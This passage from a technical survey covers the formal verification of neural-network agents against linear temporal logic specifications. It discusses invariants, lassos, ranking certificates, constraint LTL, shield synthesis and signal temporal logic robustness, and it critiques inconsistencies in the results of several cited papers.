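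Both searches can fail even when a simple invariant exists. Suppose we add a second coordinate y to the small system, with y′ = −2y clipped to [−4, 4], and start with x in [0.9, 1] and y = 0. Both |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1 must always hold. The minimal search never ends because of x, and the maximal search never succeeds because y can take any value in [−4, 4] after any number of steps. But the set where −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y = 0 is an invariant, and an engineer who guesses it can verify it in one step.

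The printed algorithm needs a correction because it tests C on the states after steps 1, 2 and so on, but not on the initial states. For the small system and the formula □(|x| ≤ 0.8), it computes [−0.6, 0.6], finds that C holds there and that the set lies inside [−1, 1], and returns "true". The formula is false because the system can start at 1. Testing C at step 0 as well fixes this.

### Lassos

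A counterexample to ◇C is a path on which C never holds. A lasso is a path that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever. If C has not held by the time the path returns, repeating the loop gives a counterexample.

The small system has a lasso that refutes ◇(x ≤ 0). It starts at 1, and the disturbances are −0.1, then 0, then 0.1 at every later step. The path is 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, … and stays at 0.2 forever. Other paths reach 0, but one that never does is enough to refute the formula. If the agent has memory, the hidden state must repeat too, since otherwise the agent might act differently the second time.

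Hosseini and colleagues search for lassos by computing, for each step t, the set of states that a path can reach without having satisfied C. Their printed algorithm reports a lasso as soon as the sets for two different steps overlap, but an overlap does not guarantee a lasso. For example, let x′ = x + 1, let x start anywhere in [0, 1], and let C be x ≥ 10. The sets for steps 0 and 1 are [0, 1] and [1, 2], which share the state 1, so the algorithm returns "false" for ◇(x ≥ 10). However, one path starts at 1, and a different path, from 0, arrives there at step 1. No path repeats a state, and every path reaches 10 by step 10, so the formula is true.

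The paper's proof that the algorithm is correct assumes that a state common to two sets occurs twice on one path. The fix is to use a single sequence of variables x₀, …, x_t in the MILP and require that x_t = x_s for some earlier step s and that the hidden states at those two steps are also equal.

Solver tolerances can also produce a false lasso. Suppose x starts at 0 and increases by 10⁻⁷ at each step. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ treats x₀ and x₁ as equal and would refute ◇(x ≥ 1), although x reaches 1 after ten million steps. A reported lasso should therefore repeat exactly when recomputed without rounding.

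In a program with finitely many states, every infinite path visits some state twice, so if "eventually" fails, there is always a lasso. Over the real numbers, a failing path may never repeat a state. For example, if x starts at 1 and x′ = x/2, the path 1, 1/2, 1/4, … never reaches 0 or returns to an earlier value. The invariant x > 0 still refutes ◇(x ≤ 0), because it holds at 1 and halving preserves it. But neither of the two 2025 searches finds this invariant, because the minimal search adds a new number at each step and the maximal search, starting from [0, 1], can never exclude 0.

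An invariant refutes ◇C only if *all* paths avoid C. Suppose the environment can choose between x′ = x/2 and x′ = 0. Some paths now reach 0, so no invariant refutes ◇(x ≤ 0). The paths that avoid 0 still never repeat a state, so no lasso refutes it either. A weaker kind of set is enough to refute it, one where at least one possible step from each state stays in the set. The positive numbers form such a set, so a path can stay positive for ever.

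### Which method can settle which formula

The table summarises the analysis of Hosseini and colleagues. Each entry means that the method succeeds in some cases, not in all.

| Formula | Methods that can prove it | Methods that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| □φ | invariant | bounded check |
| ◇φ | bounded check | lasso, invariant |
| ψ U φ | bounded check | bounded check, lasso, invariant |
| ψ R φ | bounded check, invariant | bounded check, lasso |

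A bounded check of "ψ until φ" finds any path on which ψ fails before φ has held. If φ never holds, the verifier needs a lasso or an invariant to show this, as it does for "eventually".

The entry for refuting a release with a lasso is doubtful. The paper's recipe first finds a lasso on which ψ never holds and then checks whether φ can fail within some number of steps, but the two findings may come from different paths. Suppose that on one path φ always holds and ψ never does, and on another both hold at step 0 and φ fails at step 1. Both paths satisfy ψ R φ, but the recipe refutes the formula. If φ and ψ are conditions on single states, the lasso is also unnecessary, because any violation of the release then occurs within finitely many steps.

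Invariants can prove more release formulas ψ R φ than the paper's method, which proves the stronger formula □φ instead. With a flag m that switches from 0 to 1 one step after ψ first holds, ψ R φ becomes □(m = 1 ∨ φ). An invariant over the state and the flag can prove this even if φ fails after the flag switches.

Nested formulas need combinations of these methods. For the small system, a bounded check and an invariant together prove ◇□(|x| ≤ 0.25). The bounded check shows that |x| ≤ 0.25 after four steps, and the bound holds from then on because one step takes [−0.25, 0.25] into [−0.225, 0.225]. To prove □◇C, one can look for an invariant from which every path reaches C within k steps, so that each visit to C is followed by another.

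### Always balancing a pole

Hosseini and colleagues first tested unbounded formulas on Cart Pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent sees the cart's position x and the pole's angle θ but not their velocities. They checked the formula □(θ ≤ ε ∧ |x| ≤ 1), starting with the pole upright and the cart in the centre. They used three agents: one with a single recurrent layer of 16 units, one with a single layer of 32 units, and one with two layers of 16 units each. The search went up to depth 9, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

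| Agent | ε = π/40 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/20 | ε = π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | 2.7 s, depth 2 | 2.3 s, depth 1 | 2.0 s, depth 1 | 2.3 s, depth 1 |
| 32 units | 41.3 s, depth 3, minimal invariant | timeout, depth 9 | 7,571.2 s, depth 8 | timeout, depth 9 |
| 2 × 16 units | 9.8 s, depth 1, maximal invariant | 5.3 s, depth 1, maximal invariant | 9.3 s, depth 1, maximal invariant | 11.7 s, depth 2, minimal invariant |

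According to the paper, the two-layer agent keeps the pole balanced forever, the 16-unit agent violates all four formulas, and the 32-unit agent is harder to verify.

A proof for a tight angle bound also covers every looser one, because a pole that never leans beyond π/40 never leans beyond π/10 either. The 41-second proof for the 32-unit agent therefore covers every bound in its row, and the two timeouts were avoidable. They are also hard to explain, because the states an agent can reach don't depend on ε, so the minimal search should have stopped at depth 3 in all four cases. The π/20 entry is even harder to explain. The search stopped before its depth limit without reporting an invariant, which by the printed algorithm means that it found a violation, but a violation would contradict the proof for π/40.

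The other rows have similar problems. For the 16-unit agent, the table has the π/40 formula failing later than the π/10 formula, which cannot happen because any violation of the π/10 bound also violates the π/40 bound. For the two-layer agent, a maximal invariant at depth 1 would mean that every state in the state space satisfies the condition. But the condition requires |x| ≤ 1, and the paper gives the cart's range as −4.8 to 4.8.

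The failures at depth 1 do not fit the standard Cart Pole simulation either, where an action changes the velocities first and the position and angle only one step later. After one step, every agent therefore has the same position and angle, so the formula cannot fail there for one agent and hold forever for another.

The program may differ from the printed algorithm, or the experiment may have used another version of the environment. But as published, the table is weak evidence that any of these agents balances its pole forever.

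### Eventually swinging a pendulum upright

In the second experiment, an agent applies a torque between −2 and 2 to swing a pendulum upright from an uncertain starting position. It observes the horizontal and vertical position of the pendulum's free end. Its height y is 1 when the pendulum is upright, and the formula is ◇(y ≥ 1 − ε). The agents had one layer of 10 units, one of 20, or two of 10, and the search went up to 20 steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases.

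| Agent | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 60 s, step 15 | 32 s, step 13 | 86 s, step 19 | 183 s, step 20 |
| 20 units | 2,156 s, step 19 | 6,903 s, step 20 | 5,314 s, step 20 | 6,012 s, step 20 |
| 2 × 10 units | 8,626 s, step 18 | timeout, step 20 | timeout, step 20 | timeout, step 20 |

A smaller ε makes the requirement stronger. For the two larger agents in the table, the search ended before step 20 only for ε = 0.15. A lasso found there would also have refuted the three stronger formulas by the same step. These two early results are therefore most likely proofs that the pendulum always reaches a height of 0.85, within 19 steps for one agent and 18 for the other.

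The paper says that the 10-unit agent performed worst, but the agent's row in the table is inconsistent if each entry is the earliest step at which the search proved or refuted the formula. If the agent provably reaches a height of 0.90 within 13 steps, it also reaches 0.85 within 13 steps, but the table gives 15. If instead a lasso refutes the formula for 0.90 at step 13, the same lasso refutes the formulas for 0.95 and 0.99, but the table gives steps 19 and 20. The paper does not print the failing paths, which would let a reader check whether they repeat.

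### Barrier and ranking certificates

Another way to prove an unbounded formula is to find a certificate, a function of the state whose values rule out a violation.

A barrier certificate proves "always avoid Bad". It is a function B with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 for every state in Bad.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every possible next state x′.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant, so a barrier certificate is an invariant described by a function. For the small system, B(x) = |x| − 1 proves that |x| never exceeds 1.

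A ranking certificate for "eventually reach Goal" is a nonnegative function V that falls by at least a fixed amount δ > 0 at every step until the path reaches Goal. Since V cannot fall below zero, the path must get there. For the small system and the goal |x| ≤ 0.25, V(x) = |x| works. The next value of |x| is at most |x|/2 + 0.1, so V falls by at least |x|/2 − 0.1, which is more than 0.025 when |x| > 0.25. This guarantees arrival within 30 steps, although every path actually arrives within 4.

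The fixed amount δ is necessary when V takes real values. On the path 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, x falls at every step but never reaches 0. If V takes only whole numbers, any decrease is at least 1, so a separate δ is unnecessary.

Certificates of this kind extend to every LTL formula. The verifier translates the negation of the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the path as the system runs. The automaton accepts a path if it can visit certain marked states infinitely often. The certificate must never increase, and it must fall whenever the automaton leaves a marked state. The automaton can then visit marked states only finitely often, so no path satisfies the negation, and the formula holds.

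To prove □◇(|x| ≤ 0.25) for the small system, we rule out its negation, which is that |x| stays above 0.25 from some step on. The automaton for the negation starts in state A, can move to the marked state B at any step, and can continue from B only while |x| > 0.25. Let V be 1 in state A and |x| in state B. V cannot rise when the automaton moves from A to B, because the invariant |x| ≤ 1 holds on every path, and in B it falls by more than 0.025 per step. The automaton therefore cannot stay in B forever, so the formula holds.

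Finding V by hand is difficult for larger systems. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) trains neural networks to serve as ranking certificates for digital circuits. The program runs the circuit with random inputs and trains V to behave correctly on the recorded steps. A solver then searches all possible steps for one where V fails. If it finds one, the program adds that step to the training data and retrains V. If none exists, the proof is complete, regardless of how V was trained. On 194 verification tasks, with time budgets under five hours, the method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool, and 34% and 60% more than two academic ones.

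A year later, *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues) combined the ranking function and the invariant in one network. States whose value is at most a threshold κ belong to the invariant, and the ranking conditions apply only to them, so the network no longer has to handle states that the circuit can never reach. On tasks that needed both an invariant and a ranking function, the method was faster than the leading tools in 61% of cases, and at least 100 times faster in 43%. It had no advantage for pure safety properties, where all the tools solved 80% of the tasks in under a second.

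These two papers use neural networks as proofs about circuits with finitely many states. The same approach could work for neural agents. If V is a ReLU network, a MILP solver can check its conditions with one copy of the closed loop and two copies of V, one for the current state and one for the next. The size of this problem doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. V would also need the agent's hidden state as an input, and δ would have to be well above the solver's tolerance.

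Some true formulas have no such certificate. In the doubling example, x′ = min(1, 2x) with the target "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1", the number of steps a path needs to reach 1 grows without limit as its positive starting point approaches 0. V's starting value must be at least δ times that number, so V is also unbounded near 0. A ReLU network is continuous and therefore bounded on [0, 1], so it cannot be a ranking certificate for this formula.

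## Comparing values at different moments

Each atom of LTL_ℝ refers to only one state, and "next" moves the whole atom to the following step. The grammar therefore has no direct way to require that a cart's velocity u never rise by more than 0.1 in one step, because that requires comparing u in two states.

Combining atoms can't express the 0.1 limit exactly either. If the rest of the state stays constant, the atoms in any formula compare the velocity u with finitely many thresholds. Let v be a velocity such that neither v nor v + 0.1 is a threshold. One path starts at v, moves to v + 0.1 and stays there, which is allowed. Another starts at v but moves to a slightly higher velocity than v + 0.1 and stays there, which is not allowed. If the difference is small enough, every atom has the same truth value on both paths at every step, so the formula does too.

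An approximation is possible if u has a limited range. For velocities between 0 and 1, the twenty formulas

□(u ≤ 0.05(k + 1) → ○(u ≤ 0.05k + 0.1)), for k = 0, …, 19,

together forbid every rise above 0.1 and allow every rise up to 0.05. They also forbid some of the rises in between.

### Storing the previous value

Adding a variable y to the environment's state that stores the previous value of u, so that y_{t+1} = u_t, solves this exactly. Counters and flags can be added in the same way to replace nesting. The requirement then becomes ○□(u − y ≤ 0.1), which uses an ordinary atom. The update rule for y is linear and needs no binary variables.

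The formula starts with ○ because there is no previous velocity at step 0. Without the ○, a cart that starts at velocity 1 while y starts at 0 would violate the requirement before moving. Starting y at the same value as u also avoids this.

In the small system, where the next state is x/2 + w, each step changes the state by −x/2 + w, which is at most 0.6 in magnitude. When y stores the previous value of x, separate bounds on x and y would allow a difference of 1.6, but a MILP solver can prove the exact limit of 0.6. If y starts equal to x, the set where |x| ≤ 1 and |x − y| ≤ 0.6 is also an inductive invariant, so the bound holds at every step.

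Looking back five steps takes five variables, each copying the one before it. Some facts about the whole past need only one variable. The highest value so far, for example, can be kept by taking the maximum of the stored value and the current one at each step. But a rule that a survey drone must never come within a metre of any place where it was more than ten steps earlier requires a list of places that grows with the run, so no fixed chain of copies can hold it.

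One way around this limitation is to use a non-deterministic environment. The environment may copy the drone's position into a variable s once, at any step, and the formula requires the drone to be at least a metre from s whenever more than ten steps have passed since the copy. Because the formula must hold on every path, it covers every step at which the copy could be made, and therefore every earlier position. This method doesn't work for the requirement that the drone keep returning to *some* place, because the environment could copy a place that the drone never visits again. The formula would then be false even if the drone kept returning to another place.

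### Constraint LTL

Demri and D'Souza put comparisons across time into the atoms themselves. Their logic, constraint LTL, starts from a constraint system, which is a set of values, such as the real numbers, with some relations on them, such as < and =. Bhaskar and Praveen (2022), in *Realizability Problem for Constraint LTL*, give essentially this grammar:

φ ::= R(X^{i₁}x₁, …, X^{iₙ}xₙ) | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ○φ | φ U φ

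R is one of the relations, and X^i x is the value of x after i more steps. The operator X acts on values, unlike ○, which acts on formulas.

They take an example from cloud computing, where a rise in the number v of virtual machines should come with a rise in the allocated resources r. As a formula, this is

□(v < Xv → r < Xr).

If v takes the values 2, 3, 3 and r takes the values 5, 6, 4, the condition holds at steps 0 and 1. Both values rise from step 0 to step 1. From step 1 to step 2, v stays the same, so r is allowed to fall.

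The offsets i are fixed numbers in the formula, so constraint LTL can compare values only across a bounded number of steps, as can LTL_ℝ with stored values. Storing the previous values of v and r turns the example into ○□(v_prev < v → r_prev < r), which a verifier for LTL_ℝ can check. Engineers can therefore write such requirements in constraint LTL and let the verifier add the extra variables, as long as the relations are linear.

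### LTL modulo theories

Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, allow atoms from any first-order theory. A theory determines what the values are and what symbols such as + and ≤ mean. It can describe real numbers, integers or the contents of a database. The grammar has two layers:

- λ ::= p(t₁, …, tₙ) | ¬p(t₁, …, tₙ) | λ ∧ λ | λ ∨ λ | ∃z λ | ∀z λ
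- φ ::= λ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ○φ | φ U φ | φ R φ

The terms t can contain variables, constants, functions and next values Xx. One of their examples is a counter:

x = 0 ∧ ((Xx = x + 1) U (x = 42)).

The shortest sequence that satisfies the formula is 0, 1, …, 42, which has 43 states. The quantifiers ∃ and ∀ can express further conditions on a state. Over the integers, □∃z(x = z + z) means that x is always even. Temporal operators may not appear inside a quantifier.

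The logic describes finite sequences, called traces. The last state of a trace has no successor, so "next" comes in two versions. At that state, an atom is false if it uses the strong version and true if it uses the weak one. The velocity requirement □(Xu − u ≤ 0.1) needs the weak version, since the strong one would make it false on every finite trace.

LTL_ℝ corresponds to the case with infinite sequences, linear arithmetic over the reals and no next values.

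### Satisfiability and model checking

Much of the research on these logics concerns satisfiability, which is whether a formula is true on at least one sequence of states. Verifying an agent is a model-checking problem, which means determining whether the formula is true on every path of a given system. The formula □(x ≥ 5) is satisfiable because it is true on the sequence 5, 5, 5, …, but the small system doesn't satisfy it. The formula □(x > 5) ∧ ◇(x < 0) is unsatisfiable, so no agent can obey it. Checking a list of requirements for satisfiability can therefore reveal a contradiction before anyone trains an agent.

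If a logic can describe the system, model checking reduces to satisfiability. For the small system, let Init be −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and let Step be −0.1 ≤ Xx − x/2 ≤ 0.1. The system violates φ exactly if

Init ∧ □Step ∧ ¬φ

is satisfiable. The negation is essential. Geatti and colleagues describe the test with the property itself in place of ¬φ, and their example property is that every open job position eventually closes. A positive answer then shows only that *one* run of the hiring process closes its positions.

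*Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) calls satisfiability and model checking (deciding whether a system obeys a formula) equivalent for linear-time logics. That is true only if the logic can describe the system. LTL_ℝ can't, because the description needs Step, which compares values at two moments. Satisfiability is decidable for LTL_ℝ, but model checking is undecidable for neural agents.

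### Satisfiability with two atoms

Let p stand for x ≤ 0.3 and q for x ≥ 0.6. There are four combinations of truth values, and an arithmetic solver checks each one:

| p | q | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | yes, x = 0 |
| false | true | yes, x = 1 |
| false | false | yes, x = 0.5 |
| true | true | no |

Ordinary LTL can do the rest. The program treats p and q as propositions and adds □¬(p ∧ q) to rule out the impossible combination. For example, the formula ◇□p ∧ □◇q ("eventually always p, and q again and again") is satisfiable if p and q can both be true forever, but the added condition makes it unsatisfiable. The formula □◇p ∧ □◇q remains satisfiable. An LTL solver can return the pattern p, q, p, q, …, and substituting the values from the table gives 0, 1, 0, 1, …. This substitution always works because no atom connects the value at one step with the value at the next.

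Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues (2017) used this reduction in *Consistency of Property Specification Patterns with Boolean and Constrained Numerical Signals* to look for contradictions among requirements for a robot arm, such as keeping a joint's angle below 170 degrees. If a formula compares a variable with 3.2, 5.0 and 8.5, only seven cases matter: the three thresholds and the four intervals around them. Their method checked up to 1,920 artificial requirements with 160 variables in under 500 seconds, and the real controller's 75 requirements in a few seconds.

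Their reduction, as stated, uses "if … then" to join the rule that only one case can hold at a time to the translated formula, when it should use "and". A solver could then satisfy the whole formula by breaking the rule, so every list of requirements would count as consistent. This is probably a misprint, since they report that the method can also prove inconsistency.

### Order is decidable, counting is not

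Once atoms compare values at different steps, a solver can no longer choose the value at each step independently. Satisfiability is still decidable for constraint LTL over the reals if the only relations are < and =. *Constraint LTL Satisfiability Checking without Automata* (Bersani, Frigeri and colleagues, 2018) reports that the problem is in PSPACE, the same class as for ordinary LTL.

*LTL with Local and Remote Data Constraints* (Bhaskar, 2020) explains the result with the completion property. This property guarantees that if some variables already have values that respect a consistent set of order constraints, the remaining variables can be given suitable values too. The reals have this property because there is always a real number between any two different ones, and always a larger and a smaller one. An algorithm can therefore work with only the order of the values in a short window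 of steps. If the orderings in consecutive windows agree where they overlap, real values can be assigned to the whole sequence.

The integers lack this property. If x = 0 and y = 1, no integer z satisfies x < z < y. This can change the answer for a whole formula. Consider

□(x < Xx) ∧ □(x < y) ∧ □(y = Xy),

which means that x rises for ever but stays below a constant y. Over the reals, x can be 0, 1/2, 3/4, … with y = 1. Over the integers, x would eventually pass y. Satisfiability over the integers is still decidable, also in PSPACE, but the algorithm has to rule out such sequences separately.

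Adding the constraint Xx = x + 1 makes satisfiability undecidable, as Carapelle, Kartzow and Lohrey (2013), in *Satisfiability of CTL\*, with constraints*, note. The usual proof uses two-counter machines, simple programs with two counters that they can raise by one, lower by one and test for zero. These programs can compute anything that a Turing machine can. A formula can describe one of them completely:

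- Both counters c₁ and c₂ start at 0, and the program starts at line 1.
- At every step, the current line determines the change, for instance "if the line is 3, then Xc₁ = c₁ + 1, Xc₂ = c₂ and the next line is 4".
- Eventually the program reaches its last line.

The formula is satisfiable exactly when the program halts, so satisfiability is undecidable. The velocity requirement uses the same kind of constraint. Together, Xu − u ≤ 0.1 and Xu − u ≥ 0.1 make u rise by exactly 0.1 from one moment to the next, so u can act as a counter.

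Comparing values over an unlimited distance can also make satisfiability undecidable, even without addition. Bhaskar considers atoms such as "x equals the value of y at some later step". Satisfiability is decidable if equality is the only relation, but undecidable if the logic also includes atoms such as "x is less than the value of y at some later step".

These results matter less for verifying an agent than for checking whether a list of requirements is consistent. Model checking without a time limit is already undecidable because the closed loop contains arithmetic from one step to the next, and storing a velocity adds just one variable to the problem. In consistency checking, a single limit on acceleration can take a list of requirements out of the decidable class.

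### Finite traces

On finite traces, a program can search for a satisfying sequence of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the theory is decidable, this search finds a sequence whenever one exists. If none exists, it may run for ever. In 2022 Geatti and colleagues had this problem with formulas such as

x < 0 ∧ y = 1 ∧ ((Xy > y ∧ Xx ≤ x) U (x = y)).

Here y starts above x and rises while x never does, so they can never be equal, but the search can only show that they have not been equal so far.

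A year later Geatti and colleagues added a stopping rule. After each step, the program summarises what the past implies about the current values. In the example, the summary is "x < 0 and y > 1" after both the first and second steps, and the remaining requirement is also the same. Continuing can't achieve anything new, so the program abandons this branch. If only finitely many different summaries can occur, the search always ends. They prove this for five kinds of formula. In the table, a repeated condition is one that an "until", "release" or "always" can require at many steps.

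| Restriction | Example |
|---|---|
| no comparison between steps | □(x + y > 0) |
| only "next" and "eventually" | ◇(Xx = x + 1 ∧ ○(x > 5)) |
| bounded lookback | (x < Xy) U (Xx = x + y) |
| repeated conditions only compare the order of variables and constants | (Xx > x ∧ Xy > y) U (x + y > 10) |
| repeated conditions on integers only use remainders, equality and comparisons with constants | (x and y have the same remainder modulo 3) U (x > 42) |

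Bounded lookback means chains of dependence between values have limited length. In the third example, x at one step restricts y at the next, but that value of y doesn't restrict anything further until the last comparison. Copying a value unchanged doesn't lengthen a chain. An algorithm can check whether a formula stays within a given limit, but no algorithm can determine for every formula whether any limit exists.

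The fourth row allows sums in the condition that ends the "until", because that condition only has to hold once. The requirement □(Xu − u ≤ 0.1) fits none of the rows, because it requires an arithmetic condition to hold at every step and links each velocity to the next in a chain as long as the trace.

### Building agents and shields from formulas

A formula can also be used to build an agent. In reactive synthesis, the environment chooses some variables at each step and the agent chooses the others. A program searches for a strategy for the agent that makes the formula true whatever the environment does. There is usually no separate model of the environment that could store earlier values, so comparisons between steps have to be part of the logic.

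*First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)* (Winkler, 2025) gives a method for synthesizing strategies when a specification compares values at different moments. In one example, Alice runs a computation in the cloud and wants to take tomorrow off, so today she must set a resource limit y that exceeds tomorrow's use. The computation uses x units today, and its use is never negative and rises by at most 2 units a day. The method works backwards, first computing the situations in which the agent can win in one step, then in two, and so on. Here it gives the condition y > x + 2 as enough, so if today's use is 3, Alice can set the limit to 6.

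This example lies outside the classes for which Winkler proves that the method always ends, yet it ends after two rounds. The method never ends on another example, in which the environment chooses a number u, the agent has to copy u into y, and a counter then rises from 0 until it reaches y. The agent always wins, but winning takes longer for larger u, so no finite number of rounds is enough for every u. Winkler had not yet implemented the method.

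Synthesis can also produce a shield, a program that checks each action of a trained agent and replaces it if it would break the specification. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields from formulas with arithmetic. Their running example, over the integers, is

□((x < 10 → ○(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x)),

where x is the agent's input and y its output. For the inputs 15, 15, 7, 5, 10, the agent produces 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The last output is wrong. The previous input was 5, so y must be above 9, and the current input is 10, so y must be at most 10. The shield changes 11 to 10 and leaves the other outputs alone.

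To build the shield, the method replaces each inequality with a proposition, as in the two-atom example. It also records which combinations of truth values the agent can still produce after each kind of input. An ordinary LTL synthesis tool then finds the strategy. The shield doesn't need access to the network's weights, so it works for any agent with the same inputs and outputs.

Sometimes no shield exists. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for a short explanation in such cases. They change the formula to

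□((x < 2 → ○(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x)).

If the inputs are 1 and then 2, the second output must be strictly between 1 and 2, which is impossible for an integer. The method copies the formula for k steps and searches for inputs that cause a violation whatever the agent does. It finds no such inputs for k = 1, but for k = 2 it finds 1 and 2. Some specifications fail only if the environment reacts to the agent's earlier outputs, so the method can also search for inputs that depend on those outputs. Winkler points out that the example specification is not faulty over the reals, because the agent can answer with 1.5. The method's explanation would therefore mislead an engineer whose actuator accepts fractions.

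### Proofs in Lean

Another response to undecidability is to let people write the proofs and have a computer check them. Vin and Miller (2025), in *LeanLTL*, describe a library for Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify step by step. It covers finite and infinite traces, and its formulas can contain any expression that Lean can define, including products and trigonometric functions. One of their examples is

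n = 5 ∧ □(Xn = n²) → □(n ≥ 5).

The proof uses n ≥ 5 as an inductive invariant, and one of Lean's automatic procedures shows that n ≥ 5 implies n² ≥ 5.

In another example, the distance to a car at each step is either zero or falls by at least 1, so it must eventually be below 100. Propositional LTL can't derive this, because it would replace "the distance is below 100" with a proposition that has no connection to the numbers. Vin and Miller suggest that a solver for LTL modulo theories could handle it. A solver that only tries longer and longer sequences could not prove it, because for any number of steps, the distance can start high enough to stay above 100 throughout. A human can prove it by using the distance as a ranking certificate.

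Vin and Miller call the library an initial prototype. In their largest example, a person describes two traffic lights and their queues in about ten formulas and proves that each light turns green again and again. A neural agent would be much harder to describe this way because its policy alone can have thousands of weights, and someone would still have to find the invariant.

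## Continuous time and degrees of satisfaction

LTL_ℝ describes a path only at steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. A physical system also moves between steps, where it can break a requirement that holds at every step. For example, the signal x(t) = sin(πt), with t in seconds, is 0 at every whole second. □(x ≤ 0.5) is therefore true for a verifier that uses one value per second, even though x violates the bound by reaching 1 half a second after the start.

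The cart from the first section can behave in the same way. Suppose it starts at position 9 with velocity 0.5, and the agent alternates between forces of −1 and 1 newton. Its position is exactly 9 at every step, so □(p ≤ 9.1) holds. During the first second, however, the cart rolls forward to 9.125 and back, and it repeats this every two seconds.

Sampling can also make a satisfied formula appear violated. The sine signal satisfies "eventually x ≥ 0.5" in continuous time, but its samples at whole seconds do not. Shorter steps make both errors less likely, but a bounded check with steps a tenth as long needs ten times as many copies of the closed loop to cover the same period.

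### Signal temporal logic

In signal temporal logic (STL), time is a real number and the temporal operators carry intervals of real time. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, give a full account of the logic, which they had introduced in 2004. They use it to check recorded simulations of electronic circuits. One of their requirements is that a signal x always stay between −6 and 6, and that whenever a trigger switches on, |x| drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300:

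□(|x| < 6 ∧ (↑trigger → ◇_[0,600] □_[0,300] (|x| < 1))).

The arrow ↑ marks the moment at which the trigger switches on. A formula is true or false at every time t:

- c·x ≤ d is true at t if c·x(t) ≤ d.
- ◇_[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at some time between t + a and t + b.
- □_[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at every time between t + a and t + b.
- ψ U_[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at some time t′ between t + a and t + b, and ψ is true at every time from t up to but not including t′.

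Papers differ on the endpoints in the last rule. Maler and Ničković do not require ψ at t itself. In *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025) require ψ at t′ as well. Under their rule, no signal can satisfy (x < 1) U_[0,5] (x ≥ 1), "stay below 1 until reaching 1", because x would have to be both below 1 and at least 1 at t′.

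The atoms also differ between authors. Maler and Ničković's atoms compare one variable with a constant, while other authors allow any function of the state, including the nonlinear functions that LTL_ℝ excludes.

### The same properties in discrete time

STL and bounded LTL_ℝ can express exactly the same yes/no properties if time is discrete, the atoms are linear inequalities, and all intervals are bounded. The proof translates each logic into the other.

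If the steps are h seconds apart, an interval [a, b] contains only finitely many steps, numbered m to n. The STL "until" therefore unfolds like the bounded until of LTL_ℝ, except that φ must hold at a step from m to n instead of from 0 to k. If the interval contains no step, the "until" formula is false. "Eventually" and "always" are special cases of "until" and its negation. Replacing the operators one at a time, starting with the innermost, gives a bounded LTL_ℝ formula that contains only atoms, "next", "and", "or" and "not". The other versions of "until" differ only in the steps at which ψ must hold.

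For the other direction, every bounded LTL_ℝ formula unfolds into atoms, "next", "and", "or" and "not". STL has all of these except "next", but ○φ is equivalent to ◇_[h,h] φ, which means "φ holds exactly h seconds from now".

An engineer who samples an agent at fixed steps therefore can't express any new yes/no properties by switching to STL, although intervals in seconds are easier to read than chains of "next". STL does add continuous time and a way to measure how well a path satisfies a formula.

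### Robustness

A path that stays a metre from a wall and one that stays a millimetre from it both satisfy "never touch the wall". Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, measure the difference with a number called robustness. For an atom, it is the distance from the state to the boundary of the half-space, with a minus sign if the atom is false. The other rules combine these distances:

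| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| c·x ≤ d | (d − c·x(t)) / \|c\| |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| □_[a,b] φ | the minimum for φ from t + a to t + b |
| ◇_[a,b] φ | the maximum for φ from t + a to t + b |
| ψ U_[a,b] φ | the maximum over t′ of the smaller of: φ at t′, and the minimum for ψ before t′ |

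In continuous time a minimum or maximum may not exist, so Fainekos and Pappas use the greatest lower bound and least upper bound instead.

Dividing the margin d − c·x by |c|, the length of the vector c, turns it into a distance. Without the division, x ≤ 0.4 and 2x ≤ 0.8 would have different robustness although they are the same condition. For the atom p + u ≤ 10 and the cart state (8, 1), the margin is 1 but the distance to the boundary is only 1/√2, about 0.71. An error of length 0.85 can move the state to (8.6, 1.6), which violates the atom even though the error is smaller than the margin. Some later papers omit the division, so their robustness values have the correct sign but their size is not a distance.

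The requirement that the small system reach |x| ≤ 0.4 within four steps has a robustness of 0.15. The system's worst path is 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25. The robustness of |x| ≤ 0.4 at each step is 0.4 − |x|, which gives −0.6, −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.15. "Eventually" takes the maximum of these, 0.15. On every other path |x| is also at most 0.25 after four steps, so no path has lower robustness.

The formula is true if its robustness is positive and false if its robustness is negative. Fainekos and Pappas also prove that if a path has robustness ε, the formula has the same truth value on every path that stays less than |ε| away from it at all times. In the example, shifting each state by less than 0.15, in any direction, cannot make the formula false.

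If the robustness is 0, the formula may be true or false. All three test requirements from the first section hold for the small system, but each has a path that only just satisfies it, with robustness 0.

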